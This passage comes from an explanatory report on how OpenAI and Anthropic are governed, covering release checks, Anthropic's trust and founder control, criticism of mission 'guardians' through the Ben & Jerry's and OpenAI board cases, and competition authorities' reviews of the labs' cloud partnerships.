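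OpenAI has a more direct check on releases. An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a person he designates decides whether to release it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. There seems to be no public example of the committee doing so, which makes its power hard to judge.

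A delay would also cost those involved very different amounts. If it reduced Anthropic's value by $1 billion, Amazon's projected stake would fall by $147 million, Google's by $137 million, and the founders' shares by about $100 million, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so only about $20 million of their loss would be money they planned to keep.

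### Do founders and trustees protect the mission?

Anthropic's case for the Trust starts from the harm a company can do to outsiders. A customer can refuse to pay for a bad product, and a supplier can charge more for a risky contract, but the public has no contract with Anthropic and can't demand payment for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to consider that risk. Public benefit status allows them to consider it, and the Trust is supposed to give them a reason to do so, because trustees who own no shares can remove them.

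Founder control supports the same aim more simply. Investors who want faster releases can't vote the founders out, and no company can buy Anthropic against the founders' wishes. This works only while the founders want to be careful. Their pledges reduce the financial temptation not to be, though a founder can sometimes give shares away and keep the votes. Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke.

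*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues against letting people who answer to nobody override investors. A company can reward managers for profit, but it can't easily measure or reward benefit to humanity, so these guardians have no reliable incentive to pursue it well. They may give in to investors, or they may do too much and damage both the company and their own cause.

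Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because they objected to sales in the territories Israel controls. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to keep selling there permanently, against the directors' wishes.

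Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second failure, because the board nearly destroyed the company and then lost control of it. This example is weaker because an ordinary board can also fall out with its chief executive. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Fried and Reiter accept that two cases are very little evidence about how often guardians fail, but the OpenAI case does show that guardians need the support of staff and suppliers as well as legal authority.

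Another weakness of Anthropic's trustees is that none of the four serving in October 2026 appears to have come from AI safety research. They were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote.

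The trustees could hire advisers, and a former central banker may know more than an AI researcher about standing up to a powerful industry. But trustees who can't assess a safety test themselves will depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when something is wrong. The Trust had one vacant seat in October, and a safety researcher would be a sensible choice for it.

The people who oversee the labs are harder to hold accountable. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees now elect each other and appoint most of the board. Anthropic also uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles director nominations. At OpenAI, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not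 to be dazzled by the potential for profits". For that reason, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have examined the same partnerships with a different worry, that suppliers could use them to weaken rivals. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission had ordered all five companies to provide information about the deals. Its staff raised three main concerns:

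- **Exclusivity.** Some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive rights, or required the lab to spend much of the investment on that company's cloud. This could make it expensive for a lab to switch.
- **Sensitive information.** Cloud companies could learn about a lab's technology, finances and customers that their competitors couldn't see.
- **Access to compute.** The partnerships could leave other AI developers with fewer chips and engineers.

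The staff didn't conclude that any partnership was illegal. Exclusivity has since become less of a problem, because both labs now buy from several cloud companies. The concern about access has probably grown, since the two labs have reserved far more capacity than they had when the commission began its study. A supplier that fills its data centres for one large customer has less to rent to a start-up.

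The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at all three partnerships and declined to open a full merger investigation into any of them. In 2024 it decided that Google hadn't gained "material influence" over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's UK business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify for review. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. These decisions were about whether UK merger law applied, so they don't show the deals were harmless. They came before the much larger investments of 2026.

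In 2024, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments as part of the search monopoly case against the company. Anthropic objected that losing Google's money would help its larger competitors, and the department dropped the request in March 2025. The objection was reasonable when Anthropic was short of cash, but it would be less convincing after a listing that raised more than $80 billion.

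The Federal Trade Commission has continued to investigate Microsoft's cloud and AI business, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors. There seems to be no public case against any of the three partnerships. Regulators could leave the partnerships intact and address the information problem by barring a cloud company's own model developers from seeing a lab's orders, usage and prices. An outside auditor would need to check who had opened those records, because a lab can't see what happens inside its supplier.
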